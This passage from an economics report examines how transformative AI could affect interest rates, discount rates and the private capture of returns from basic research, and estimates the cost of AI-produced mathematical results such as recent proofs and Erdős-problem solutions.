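The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The oldest data start in 1985, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily, and the four economies tend to grow and slow down together. Populations also aged during those decades, which affected interest rates too. The 2023 draft describes a causal test using news of patents, but the test was unfinished. No country in the data grew at close to 30% a year.

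In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Critics of this inference question whether an extra dollar would lose much value. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) distinguishes between kinds of economic growth. More of the same goods would soon stop making people much happier, but new kinds of goods might not. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception, citing Philip Trammell's result that new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high forever. A comment on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* gives the example that people might want money more than ever if it could buy them another century of life. Another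 commenter reasonably replies that this weakens the case without refuting it, since low rates would still be some evidence that most investors do not expect such AI soon.

If these critics are right, fast growth would make research that pays off slowly more valuable. In the extreme case where an extra dollar keeps all its value as people get richer, θ is effectively zero, and r stays at 2% while the economy grows at 30%.

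Chow and colleagues mention another exception. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, a boom that enriched everybody equally would not raise interest rates. This exception is less encouraging, because a discovery that enriched everybody equally would then not make anyone better off.

### Why safe rates may barely rise

The simple Ramsey rule also assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. When they do not, they save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. In a common version of the rule, uncertainty subtracts ½θ²v from r, where v is the variance of growth. At θ = 2, if growth typically misses its average by 20 percentage points, v is 0.04 and the safe interest rate is eight points lower than if growth were certain. Investors could therefore expect AI to speed up growth enormously and still accept low interest on a safe bond.

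*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates AI's productivity gains from technology companies' spending. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and their forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. The paper calculates that for this spending to be worthwhile, AI must make its part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive. Its model treats this jump as a boom that could happen again, with a probability of about 4% a year after 2030.

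The effect on interest rates depends on how much of the economy AI takes over and how much people dislike risk. With θ at 1, risk aversion (which this model sets separately from θ) at 3, and AI making up nearly the whole economy, the safe real rate rises from 3.6% to 4.2%. The equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets, rises from 0.4% to 3.5%. If AI stays between 8% and 39% of the economy, the safe rate rises by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and the premium by at most 0.6 percentage points.

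The safe rate rises so little because the next boom may not come. People get richer on average, but 24 years out of 25 have no boom, and cautious savers want money for those years. A share in the whole economy pays best just after a boom, when everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters least, so investors demand a higher expected return to hold one.

### The right discount rate for risky research

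The benefit of most research is more like a share of output than a safe bond. If a discovery's benefit is a fixed share of output, it is largest when the economy booms, so the funder should discount the expected benefit at the safe rate plus a risk premium.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, when AI makes up nearly the whole economy, possible booms raise expected growth from 2.0% to 5.7%. The return that investors require on a claim to the whole economy rises from 4.0% to 7.7%. The gap between the two stays at 2%, as it should when θ is 1, so the 20-year delay factor stays at 0.67. A funder who used the safe rate of 4.2% instead would count the growth that a boom might bring but ignore the risk that it never arrives. The gap would then be −1.5%, and waiting 20 years would appear to make the discovery 36% more valuable.

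The premium applies only to risks that a project shares with the economy. The risk that an experiment fails because its hypothesis was wrong needs no premium, because the yearly benefit in the project-value formula already averages over that possibility, and a funder with many projects can expect some to succeed. Research that would be most useful in bad times, such as work on crop failures, should have a lower discount rate than a safe bond because it works as insurance.

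### One researcher's two opposite forecasts

Interest rates also depend on who owns the AI. Caleb Maresca of New York University has written two papers on this, with opposite results.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to replace much human labour and the rich to control most of that AI. Capital then gives its owners a claim on future AI workers as well as its ordinary return, so households will pay more to borrow than capital currently earns. One-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% if households did not compete for wealth. Every household saves more, so none becomes richer relative to the others, and the extra saving lowers the productive return on capital.

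This would be very bad for basic research, because interest rates rise before growth does. If one-year rates were 13% instead of 3% for just five years, all later benefits would lose about 39% of their present value. A government would have little reason to use such a rate for public projects, though. The rate is high partly because households are competing for position, and society gains nothing from that competition.

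In Maresca's second paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This model differs in that some workers cannot buy risky assets. *AI could send interest rates higher*, from the financial newsletter The Breakdown, quotes the explanation that these workers save desperately as machines threaten their wages. Their savings can go only into safe assets, which pushes the safe rate down. The equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%.

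Even with a safe rate of zero and growth of 11%, slow research whose payoff rises and falls with the AI economy would have to return more than 20% a year to compete with other risky investments. That makes r − g at least 9%, so a 20-year delay would reduce the value of each dollar of research benefits to at most 17 cents. A government could borrow at the safe rate, but taxpayers would still bear the risk of a disappointing boom.

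Maresca told readers of the second paper that the two results "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is very wide, and neither model gives much reason to treat the safe interest rate as a direct measure of expected growth.

### Where real interest rates stand in late 2026

Long-term real interest rates are higher than in 2020 but far below what the simple Ramsey rule would give for explosive growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, examined the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate at which the economy would settle once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates for the United States rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and the end of 2025. That reverses only a small part of the earlier decline. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, estimated that rich countries' natural rate fell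 by about five points over half a century.

In 2026, economists were still puzzled that interest rates showed no sign of an AI boom. In March, Basil Halperin discussed why rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). In August, Klein compared the present with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and judged that real rates were lower than they should be if AI was about to bring another lasting boom (*AI, Productivity, and Rates*, 2026).

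To test whether the one-point rise was an early sign of faster growth from AI, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate during three-day periods around 26 dates on which leading companies released new models. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, although they should have risen if AI had been behind the rise. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise and news from the central bank for none of it, and the researchers call the rest a puzzle.

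Their method would miss any change in expectations that built up gradually between releases. But Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern over longer periods, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds, including inflation-linked ones, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. For some bonds, the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

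Good news about AI seems to lower interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest. In a simple model with θ at 2, the fall in rates after the average AI release implies that investors expected consumption growth to be about 0.05 points lower a year, and it is hard to see why better AI would reduce growth. The fall in rates could also mean that investors thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, had become slightly less likely.

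Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect more growth. AI might enrich people who already own risky assets while workers save more, as in Maresca's second model. It might also send more income to wealthy households that save a lot. Or growth might make government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra points of growth for 30 years would reduce US government debt from about 120% of yearly output to 65%. Investors might then accept a lower yield on government bonds even if the underlying interest rate had gone up. The bond data cannot show which explanation is right, but a study by Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves and rose around releases of models that anyone could download. That would fit the idea that the effect on yields depends on who gets the gains.

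Policymakers are also divided. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, expects companies to borrow heavily to invest in AI and households to save less because they expect higher wages, both of which would raise real rates. He has already raised his long-run estimate modestly. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the central bank, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, expect AI to lower production costs, which would allow lower rates. Their argument is mainly about inflation, and cheaper goods do not in themselves make people more willing to postpone spending. Among commentators, the economist Tyler Cowen predicts that real rates will rise for a considerable time, which he calls a bold forecast. The large bond investor PIMCO argues in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* that AI may lower real rates over the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth.

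For basic research, the reason interest rates have risen since 2020 matters as much as the size of the rise. If rates had risen because investors expected growth to be one percentage point higher, the value of slow projects would have stayed about the same at θ = 1. If the rise is permanent and growth stays as it was, slow projects may have lost nearly half their value.

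## Who captures the returns from basic research

A company counts only the benefits it expects to collect from a discovery, so it can value that discovery very differently from another funder facing the same interest rate. Its income depends on the share of the benefits it captures, s, and the displacement rate, d, and AI could change both.

### Why companies underfund knowledge that others can use

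Two papers from around 1960 contain most of the theory. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson observed that successful basic research is often useful in many fields, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. The laser, developed in the 1960s, came to be used in printers, fibre-optic cables, bar code scanners, eye surgery and DVD players over the next three decades. Jones and Summers give the example of research on bacteria from Yellowstone National Park that thrive in extreme conditions. That research led to the gene-copying method on which the biotechnology industry depends. To profit from it, a company that had paid for the original research would have needed a business in an industry that hardly existed.

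A company that cannot use a finding might try to sell it. Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why this is difficult. Buyers cannot judge what knowledge is worth until they have it, and then they no longer have to pay for it. Patents solve this problem for many inventions, but nobody can patent a law of nature. Charging for knowledge is also wasteful, because ideas are nonrival and any price will keep some people from using them. The best price for existing knowledge is therefore zero, but at that price companies have no reason to produce more.

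Arrow was also concerned about risk. Research often fails, and no insurer will fully cover the loss, because researchers who were paid whether or not they succeeded would have less reason to try hard. Investors are also not good at predicting which companies will succeed. Jones and Summers cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm in which the partners' first scores for young companies had almost no relation to how those companies later performed. Arrow concluded that a free market would spend too little on research, especially basic research.

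Some companies fund basic research anyway. Nelson thought companies with "fingers in many pies" were the most likely to do so, because a broad business has a better chance of finding a use for a surprising result. The chemical company Du Pont let Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no product in mind because it expected almost any new chemistry to be worth something to it. His work led to nylon. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, paid Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson to do astrophysics because it was relevant to microwave transmission and communication satellites.

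### How much of their basic research French companies can use

In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) built Nelson's idea into a model of an economy with ten broad industries. A basic discovery always improves a product in the industry the company was targeting, and sometimes has further uses in other industries. The company can exploit those further uses only where it already does business, so a company in two of the ten industries expects to exploit a fifth of those uses.

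Basic discoveries also help other companies' applied research. In the model's estimates, an applied innovation typically improves a product by 5.0%, but by 7.9% if it builds on a recent basic discovery. This advantage lasts about eight and a half years on average, and the discoverer earns nothing from it.

Nobody can observe these spillovers directly, so the researchers inferred them from what companies spend. If Nelson was right, companies that operate in more industries should do relatively more basic research. The researchers used 13,708 yearly records from 2000 to 2006 from the French research ministry's R&D survey, which asks companies to report basic and applied spending separately. Among companies of similar size, the ratio of basic to applied spending was about three percentage points higher for each additional industry, a difference equal to half the average ratio for companies in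 a single industry.

Cause and effect could run the other way, since being good at basic research may lead a company to expand into new industries. French nationalisations in the 1980s provide a way to check. The government nationalised many companies and merged them, often with unrelated businesses, to create national champions. Companies in which the state had held shares at that time were still active in about 1.5 more industries two decades later. The estimated effect of being in more industries more than doubled when it was based only on variation linked to this earlier state ownership. State ownership might have changed these companies' research in other ways, but the result held up after adjusting for continued state ownership, research subsidies and links with universities.

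Companies fail to exploit an estimated 68% of the uses that basic research has in other industries. Customers and later inventors benefit too, so the share of the returns that companies capture, s, is not simply the remaining 32%.

The table compares the French economy with three alternatives in the model. In the last one, an ideal planner decides who does which research.

| | France as it was | Best uniform subsidy | Best separate subsidies | Ideal planner |
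|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for applied research | 10% | 30% | 11% | – |
| Subsidy for companies' basic research | 10% | 30% | 49% | – |
| Workers in applied research | 13.3% | 16.0% | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| Workers in basic research | 1.1% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Yearly growth | 1.35% | 1.68% | 1.71% | 1.88% |
| Gain, as a share of consumption | – | 0.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The planner would raise researchers' share of the workforce only slightly, from 14.4% in the French economy to 16.9%. The main problem is the split between basic and applied research. Only 7% of researchers do basic research, and the planner would raise this to 40% while cutting applied research.

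A market can do too much applied research. A company that improves a rival's product also takes over the rival's sales, so its profit can exceed the value of the improvement. Applied researchers also profit from basic discoveries that someone else paid for. Most rich countries offer a uniform research subsidy through their tax systems, which makes this worse. It encourages some additional basic research but also draws more people into applied work, which already has too many. Even the best uniform subsidy achieves only 13% of the planner's gain, while subsidising basic research at a much higher rate achieves 61%.

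Companies could relabel applied projects as basic to get subsidies meant for basic research. Akcigit and colleagues tested this in the model and found that separate subsidies for basic research remain worthwhile unless about half of applied research passes as basic.

These results depend heavily on how the model distinguishes the two kinds of research. When the researchers removed basic research from the model, the best policy was to discourage research. They also had to use patents from public institutions as a proxy for basic research, and companies in the model cannot license a discovery to an industry they are not in. The direction of the result fits both Nelson's argument and the French companies' behaviour, but the exact subsidy rates are less certain.

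### What society gets back

Jones and Summers avoided having to trace spillovers by looking at the economy as a whole. Imagine that a country stops all research for a year and then carries on with the same projects as before. It saves a year's research budget, but it reaches every later level of technology a year late. If technology would have raised incomes by g that year, people are poorer by about that percentage in every later year. The return on each dollar of research is therefore

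(g / r) ÷ (x / y)

where x is research spending and y is total output. The top half, g/r, is the present value of being g percent richer forever, and the bottom half is the share of output that the research cost. For the United States, (1.8% ÷ 5%) ÷ 2.7% gives the $13.30 per dollar from the earlier calculation. At a discount rate of 2% the return is $33.30, and at 10% it is $6.70.

This calculation accounts for failed projects because x includes their cost. It excludes profits that one company takes from another, since these do not raise total output.

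The formula assumes the benefit starts immediately and never ends. A 20-year lag, as before, cuts the $13.30 to $4.90. Jones and Summers also calculate the discount rate at which research would just break even. It is 67% with no delay, 20% with the average lag of 6.5 years, and 11% with a 20-year lag.

Jones and Summers defend the assumption that benefits last forever, even though new products constantly replace old ones. In their example, one program makes workers more productive, and then a better program replaces it. The second program adds its own improvement to the first one's, so the original gain survives. For society, d can therefore be close to zero even when the company that wrote the first program loses all its customers.

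Jones and Summers cautiously estimate that R&D returns an average of about $5 to society per dollar spent, after allowing for delay and the cost of new machines. Counting longer lives and improvements in quality that official statistics miss could raise the estimate to $10 or $20. A company that only just breaks even on research that returns $5 to society per dollar spent captures a fifth of the benefit. These figures cover all R&D, and companies probably capture a smaller share of the benefit from basic research.

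Governments face a milder version of the same problem. Research in one country raises incomes in others, so a government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens also has an s below 1.

### How automation shortens an innovator's lead

Ando and colleagues found that rivals' research was already shortening the life of innovations before the current wave of AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how AI might speed this up and how companies might respond by choosing different research.

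Companies in the model invent things by combining existing ideas. Thomas Edison, for example, got the idea for a domestic lighting network by combining his light bulb with the way gas companies distributed gas. A company can combine ideas that are close together, which usually works but brings only an incremental improvement. Or it can combine distant ideas, which succeeds less often but brings a more radical one. A successful innovator has a monopoly until the next innovator comes along, and the monopoly is worth

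yearly profit ÷ (r + d)

where d is the rate at which new innovations arrive.

AI helps researchers combine ideas of every kind, but it helps most when the ideas come from distant fields, because it gives researchers access to knowledge they lack. This encourages radical work. But rivals have the same AI, and cheaper research attracts new companies, so innovations arrive faster and each innovator's monopoly is shorter.

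Shorter monopolies would not be enough to discourage companies from radical work if they reduced the value of every innovation by the same proportion. The model also assumes that a radical discovery opens up more new research for rivals, who then catch up with the innovator sooner. This matters little when displacement is rare. With a discount rate (r) of 5%, doubling the displacement rate (d) reduces the monopoly's value by 14% if d starts at 1%, but by 48% if it starts at 50%.

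Automation therefore favours radical work at first and incremental work later. In the main simulation, automating the first 10% of research tasks reduces the difficulty of combining distant ideas by 17% of its original level. Going from 80% to 90% reduces it by only 3% of that level, while the threat from rivals keeps growing. Companies choose increasingly distant combinations until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then start moving back towards closer ones. In a second simulation, radical discoveries bring larger gains but create more opportunities for rivals, and research companies interfere with each other less. Companies then start moving back when AI does about 25% of tasks.

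Knowledge can keep growing faster even as innovations become more incremental, because there are more of them. If innovations arrive twice as often and each adds 30% less, growth still rises by 40%. In the main simulation, growth continues to rise after companies begin to cut back on radical work. In the second simulation, growth peaks when AI does about 70% of research tasks, and further automation slows it.

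Bazzichi and colleagues show that without the assumption about rivals' opportunities, more automation would always favour radical work. The assumption seems plausible, since a surprising discovery does attract followers, but they did not estimate the strength of this effect from data. The turning points of 80% and 25% only illustrate possible results from the model.

In two models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues review, the order is reversed. AI favours incremental research until it is powerful enough to make novel research attractive. The data they cite are mixed. Natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, but the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5%. But after the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown. Neither finding measures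 how quickly rivals displace an innovator.

In the model, companies do less radical work than would be best for society unless a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by more than about 172%. They consider the profit they will lose to their successors but not what everyone else gains from those successors' work. Radical innovation differs from basic research, but both have this problem because others do much of the valuable follow-up.

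The project-value formula shows how much displacement can matter to a company. Take the discovery with a 20-year lag that was worth about $335 billion to society at r − g = 2%. Suppose a company would collect a fifth of the $10 billion yearly benefit, and d is 10%, so that the company's lead lasts ten years on average. The discovery's value to the company is

V = 0.2 × $10 billion × 0.67 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = $11.2 billion

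or about 3% of the value to society. Without displacement it would be worth $67 billion to the company.

Even $11.2 billion may be too high, because the formula accounts for displacement only after the benefits begin, and rivals might make the discovery first. If there were a 10% chance of that each year, the company would have only a 14% chance of finishing a 20-year project first, and the project would be worth about $1.5 billion. For a three-year project, the chance would be 74%. A race between companies with powerful AI would therefore especially discourage slow research.

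### What happens when AI developers ignore spillovers

Like firms that fund basic research, AI developers collect only part of the benefit from their research, which could slow investment in AI. *GATE* (2025) presents a model from the research group Epoch AI in which spending on AI automates more tasks, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more AI. In the model, an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions in the interest of consumers as a whole. Real developers would invest less than this planner because they don't collect the full benefit.

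GATE's users can correct for this by adding a "research wedge", which makes research on chips and software look less productive to the planner. With a wedge of 10, the planner treats ten dollars of research spending as if it were one dollar.

In the standard version of the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. That is some 65 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent on capital that year. The wedge alone barely changes the best amount, but it falls to about 15% of world output when the planner is also unsure whether AI will ever be able to do more than 30% of tasks.

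The growth estimates combine the effects of the wedge, this uncertainty and a third change, which prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. In the standard version, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. With all three changes, growth is 12% at 40% automation and still becomes explosive near full automation. These results do not show how much of the slowdown comes from the wedge.

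A wedge of 10 also reduces a developer's return on research far less than capturing only a tenth of the benefits would. Research spending in GATE has steeply diminishing returns. The duplication exponent in the idea production function, λ, is set at 0.14 for chips, so dividing research spending by ten reduces progress in chip design by only 28%. The wedge leaves the return on building more chips unchanged. It is too harsh in one respect, because it reduces society's return on research as well as the developer's, as Epoch AI notes in its documentation.

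The economist Ben Golub pointed out in a review of the model for Epoch AI that developers may ignore harms as well as benefits. The market could therefore invest too much in AI rather than too little.

*GATE* suggests that AI research can attract a great deal of money despite its spillovers. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so a developer who could automate their jobs would need only a small share of the gains to become very rich. We can infer little from this about other sciences, because *GATE* leaves out technological progress outside AI and most basic research offers no comparable reward.

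### Whether a very large AI company could capture more

Nelson's argument also suggests that AI could make companies more willing to fund basic research. A company whose AI systems work in every industry would be more diversified than Du Pont or Bell ever was. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, a company active in all ten industries could exploit every use of its discoveries. If it found a new principle in materials science, it could keep it secret while its own AI agents looked for uses in batteries, computer chips and medical implants. It could also spread the risk of failure over thousands of projects. And if it owned most of the world's automated researchers, it would have fewer rivals, which would lower d.

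A company that sells AI to an industry won't necessarily collect the profits from that industry's discoveries. If customers can choose between several similar AI systems, competition will push down prices and the customers will keep most of the benefit. Secrets will also be harder to keep if rivals' AI can make the same discoveries independently. A company without rivals might have less reason to innovate. Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

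AI companies' publications give the argument some support. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. OpenAI, later one of Google's main competitors, built its GPT models on that design. By 2023 companies had become more guarded. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety.

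Google DeepMind's work on proteins followed a similar course. The company released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, along with a free database of predicted structures, and outside scientists did much of the basic research that followed. When it published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it held back the code for about six months, then released it for non-commercial use only. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs.

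In these cases, the companies became more secretive as the research came closer to something they could sell, as one would expect if they were trying to capture more of the returns. But they also gave away results that were very valuable to competitors and to science, perhaps partly because good researchers want to publish. A few famous examples cannot settle the question, particularly since outsiders do not know what the companies kept secret.

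Greater secrecy would not necessarily help research as a whole, because people cannot build on discoveries they don't know about. Suppose secrecy raised the share of a discovery's benefit that a company captures from 20% to 40% but halved the total benefit. The company would earn as much as before, and society would lose half the value.

There is also a limit to how much a higher captured share can raise the value of research to a company. A company that went from capturing a fifth of the benefit to all of it would value its research five times as highly. But with d at 10%, a rise in r − g from 2% to 12% would reduce the value of the 20-year project by a factor of about 14.

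## How automation changes the cost of basic research

Even when a higher discount rate removes most of a discovery's value, the research can still be worth funding if its cost falls enough. The $10-billion-a-year discovery with a 20-year lag falls in value from about $335 billion to $7.6 billion when r − g rises from 2% to 12%. If the research was only just worth its cost at 2%, that cost would have to fall by a factor of 44 for it to be worth funding at 12%.

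Many projects are worth more than they cost before r − g rises, so they need a smaller fall in cost to remain worth funding. If the research behind this discovery cost $100 billion, its cost would need to fall only 13-fold, and if it cost $1 billion, it would be worth far more than its cost at either rate. Smaller rises in r − g also require smaller cost reductions. A 1.8-fold fall in cost offsets a rise from 2% to 3%, and a fall of about 4.5-fold offsets a rise from 2% to 5%.

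These figures assume that the funder pays the whole cost at the start. If the funder instead spreads it over the 20 years, in instalments that grow with the economy, the higher rate reduces the present value of the later instalments too. A 20-fold fall in cost would then offset the rise to 12%.

### What two famous proofs cost

Mathematics is a good place to look for savings on this scale because mathematicians need little besides time to think. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, reports that mathematics is also where AI has improved most visibly.

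The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, reached the proof 88 hours after the first one started. Another model then took 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, about a year's work for 440 full-time researchers.

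OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This can be roughly checked against the agents' output, which was about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text, each a little shorter than a word) on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried at the time. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million, but $15 million is probably the fairer figure, since OpenAI did not know in advance which problem its agents would solve. Neither figure includes the text that the agents read, and the internal model that OpenAI used may cost more or less to run than Astra.

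The computing bill does not include the considerable work that people did. OpenAI's staff started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and began passing the best ideas between groups.

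Scientific American reported that the approach behind the proof came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two others, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already spent about a year developing it with the help of AI. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work, but a rumour about them prompted its project. Even a rumour can save a funder money by indicating which problems are within reach.

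On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he dates the first step to 6 October and the finished result to 16 November. Alpöge chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, after which, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

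Alpöge did not disclose how much computing the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The anonymous blogger guesses that it took at least 1,000 times as much as one of the blogger's own projects, which cost $1,300. That would put the cost of the proof at $1.3 million or more, but there is no good evidence for the guess.

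The cost also includes an earlier attempt. In August, Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but it produced a substantial partial result that Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". Anthropic's mathematicians then spent time working out what Claude had found and how it related to earlier work.

### Cheap checking and expensive understanding

Checking a proof that AI has written in ordinary mathematical language can cost much more than producing it. Google DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". An expert would have had to read about 15 solutions, on average, to find a correct one.

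Lean removes most of the work of checking a proof. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Even so, dozens of people compiled it within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checking program took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64.

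Checking the proof took so little effort partly because volunteers had already spent years building Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems on which it depends. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing the faster checker that summer and autumn, after AI had become good at finding bugs in the older ones. The new checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

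A person still has to check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Mathematicians have known for two decades that the Poincaré conjecture is true, but *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that produced a short, valid disproof of a formal version that was missing a condition.

Understanding a proof takes much more work than checking it. The written-out draft of the Riemann proof is more than 250,000 pages long, although Alpöge expects it to become far shorter. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, trusts the computer's result but does not yet understand why the hypothesis is true. "I have to do the work," he told the Associated Press (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

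In basic research, much of the benefit of a result can come from the ideas behind it. Most mathematicians already believe the Riemann hypothesis, for example, so much of the benefit of a proof would come from new ideas they could use elsewhere. Until someone extracts those ideas, the yearly benefit, B, may be small.

### What ordinary open problems cost

Companies choose which results to announce and seldom mention their failures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, calls the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and set out to measure how often AI models succeed. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He judged that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models then made one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had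 to write their proofs in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none. Counting Astra's failures, each solution cost about $10,000, perhaps two months' pay for a junior researcher. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. It settled three more problems, including one that Erdős first posed in 1931, but the total cost rose to over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

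The cost of solving a problem varied widely. Astra settled one conjecture about networks in all six of its attempts, once for $47, but failed to settle another 56 conjectures in 172 attempts. A funder can buy more solutions by spending more, but each one costs more as the easier problems run out.

OpenAI has published much lower figures. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an early version of Astra solved ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. The tokens "needed to find solutions" would have cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem, at an older model's prices. Astra's prices were later about twice as high. Willison (2026) read the $2,000 as the cost of each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI staff also helped turn the arguments into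 papers.

Routine problems now cost very little to attempt. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public theorem-proving service that attempts problems from a university mathematics competition for 17 cents each, including failed attempts.

| Result | Cost of computing | Does it include failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | "Millions of dollars"; about $15 million at public prices | The $15 million covers the other problems OpenAI tried |
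| Riemann hypothesis | Not published | – |
| Erdős problems, one attempt each | About $10,000 per solution | Yes |
| Erdős problems, with extra attempts | About $44,000 per solution | Yes |
| OpenAI's ten problems | About $200 per solution | Apparently not |
| Competition problems | $0.17 per problem | Yes |

A theorem that costs $10,000 does not have to be very useful to be worth buying. With r − g at 12% and a 20-year lag before it is used, it would pay for itself if it produced about $13,000 a year in benefits worldwide, at today's scale. But pure mathematics often takes longer than that to be applied. With a 60-year lag, the same theorem would have to be worth $1.6 million a year.

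### Why cheaper AI does not make discoveries equally cheap

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Such estimates depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of about 24-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only threefold on another.

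If research costs fell 13-fold a year, they would fall 44-fold in about 18 months. Some mathematical work has become cheaper at a similar pace. A Google DeepMind system solved 66 of 100 research problems with known solutions, with a spending limit of $100 per problem. Moalla and colleagues matched that score with a $25 limit using one model, and with a limit below $9 using a newer one.

A benchmark, however, has the same questions every year. In research, nobody has to pay for the same discovery twice, so researchers move on to unsolved problems, which tend to be harder. These problems also need the newest models, which are usually expensive. The four older or rival models solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures within their budgets, regardless of how much cheaper they had become at answering old test questions.

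Benchmark questions also come with an answer key, while a researcher has to choose a question worth asking and then find out whether the answer is right, which may require an experiment. The price of a token also does not show what it cost to develop the model. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Some of that money went to training models that later helped with mathematics.

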